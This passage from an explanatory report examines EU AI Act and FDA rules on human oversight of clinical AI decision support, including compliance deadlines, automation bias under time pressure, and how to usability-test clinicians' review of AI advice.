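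For most medical AI, these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), companies whose AI medical devices need assessment by an independent body now have until August 2, 2028 to comply, 12 months longer than before. The Act also includes emergency patient triage systems in a separate list of high-risk uses. The deadline for systems on that list is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Some triage software may therefore have to comply eight months before other emergency tools.

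Many products could stay outside the rules for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. An ECG program that a private hospital bought in 2027 might never come under Article 14.

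The amendments, whose official text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allow the European Commission to limit how it applies to medical devices. The Commission may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, among others, where device law protects people at least as well, and it must specify the limits by August 2, 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so it could reduce what a company must do about oversight without reducing the hospital's duties.

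The rules could change again. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Training is the only related duty that already applies. The amended Article 4 requires companies and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the setting in which staff use it, but does not require them to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

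Making people aware of automation bias may help somewhat but is unlikely to be enough. Wrong advice misled many of the prescribing students even though they had been told to double-check it, and it lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

### Is urgency the right place to draw the line?

One of the two claims in FDA's position is that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This is plausible, especially when the review means reading about an algorithm or searching a chart.

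The other claim is that automation bias increases when action is urgent. Swaroop and colleagues found such an increase among lay people who saw the advice first, but the pathologists made no more negative consultations under a countdown than without one, and the trauma experiment had no unhurried group for comparison. FDA states the claim more firmly than this evidence allows. Its rule does not depend on this claim, though, because a review is not a safeguard if the clinician has no time for it, even if she would have followed the same advice with more time.

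The lawyer Brad Thompson also raised a legal objection in 2022, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. He argued that FDA had added time-critical decisions to a law that does not mention them, and that this restricted both developers and physicians. The four conditions do not mention time. FDA's 2026 version is probably easier to defend because it ties urgency only to independent review, which takes time.

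Delay can also harm patients. If a company needs months to obtain clearance for a useful stroke alert, some patients will go without it. This drawback of FDA's approach has to be weighed against the errors that an untested alert might cause. A hospital that required a full review of every urgent alert would also add a delay at the bedside.

As an invented example, suppose 100 stroke alerts include 10 false ones and a three-minute check catches 6 of them. If treatment waits for the check, the 90 patients having a stroke lose a combined 270 minutes, or 45 minutes for each error caught. That delay would not be justified if a false alert led only to an unnecessary scan, but it could be if the alert led straight to a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding. If the team can prepare treatment during the check, the delay may disappear.

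FDA's approach is weakest for decisions that are not urgent. In several examples of acceptable software, FDA assumes the clinician will have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the advice. But people who have time for a review may still skip it, as the prescribing students often did, so urgency only roughly predicts where errors will go unnoticed.

### Testing with busy clinicians

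According to FDA's guidance, companies may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the software's advice. When FDA was asked in March what kind of testing would be suitable, it said it had no specific recommendations but might ask for test results if it doubted that a product was exempt. In the 2026 guidance, FDA also advises companies to show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user. This should help a busy physician, but FDA does not suggest a way to measure whether it does.

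Clinicians who can find and explain the software's sources in a quiet room may be unable to review them in a hurry, so a simple usability test could miss the problem. To detect it, a company would also have to test clinicians while they are looking after several patients.

Products that FDA regulates as devices may face more realistic tests. FDA's separate 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing devices with representative users under realistic conditions, but it does not specify how many patients or interruptions a test of AI advice should include.

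DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in real clinical settings. Researchers who follow it should report how they evaluated usability and how far users agreed with the system, but they don't have to compare busy clinicians with unhurried ones.

In Europe, technical standards could eventually fill the gap. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act, so a standard on human oversight could specify the workload for a test. According to the European Parliament timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.
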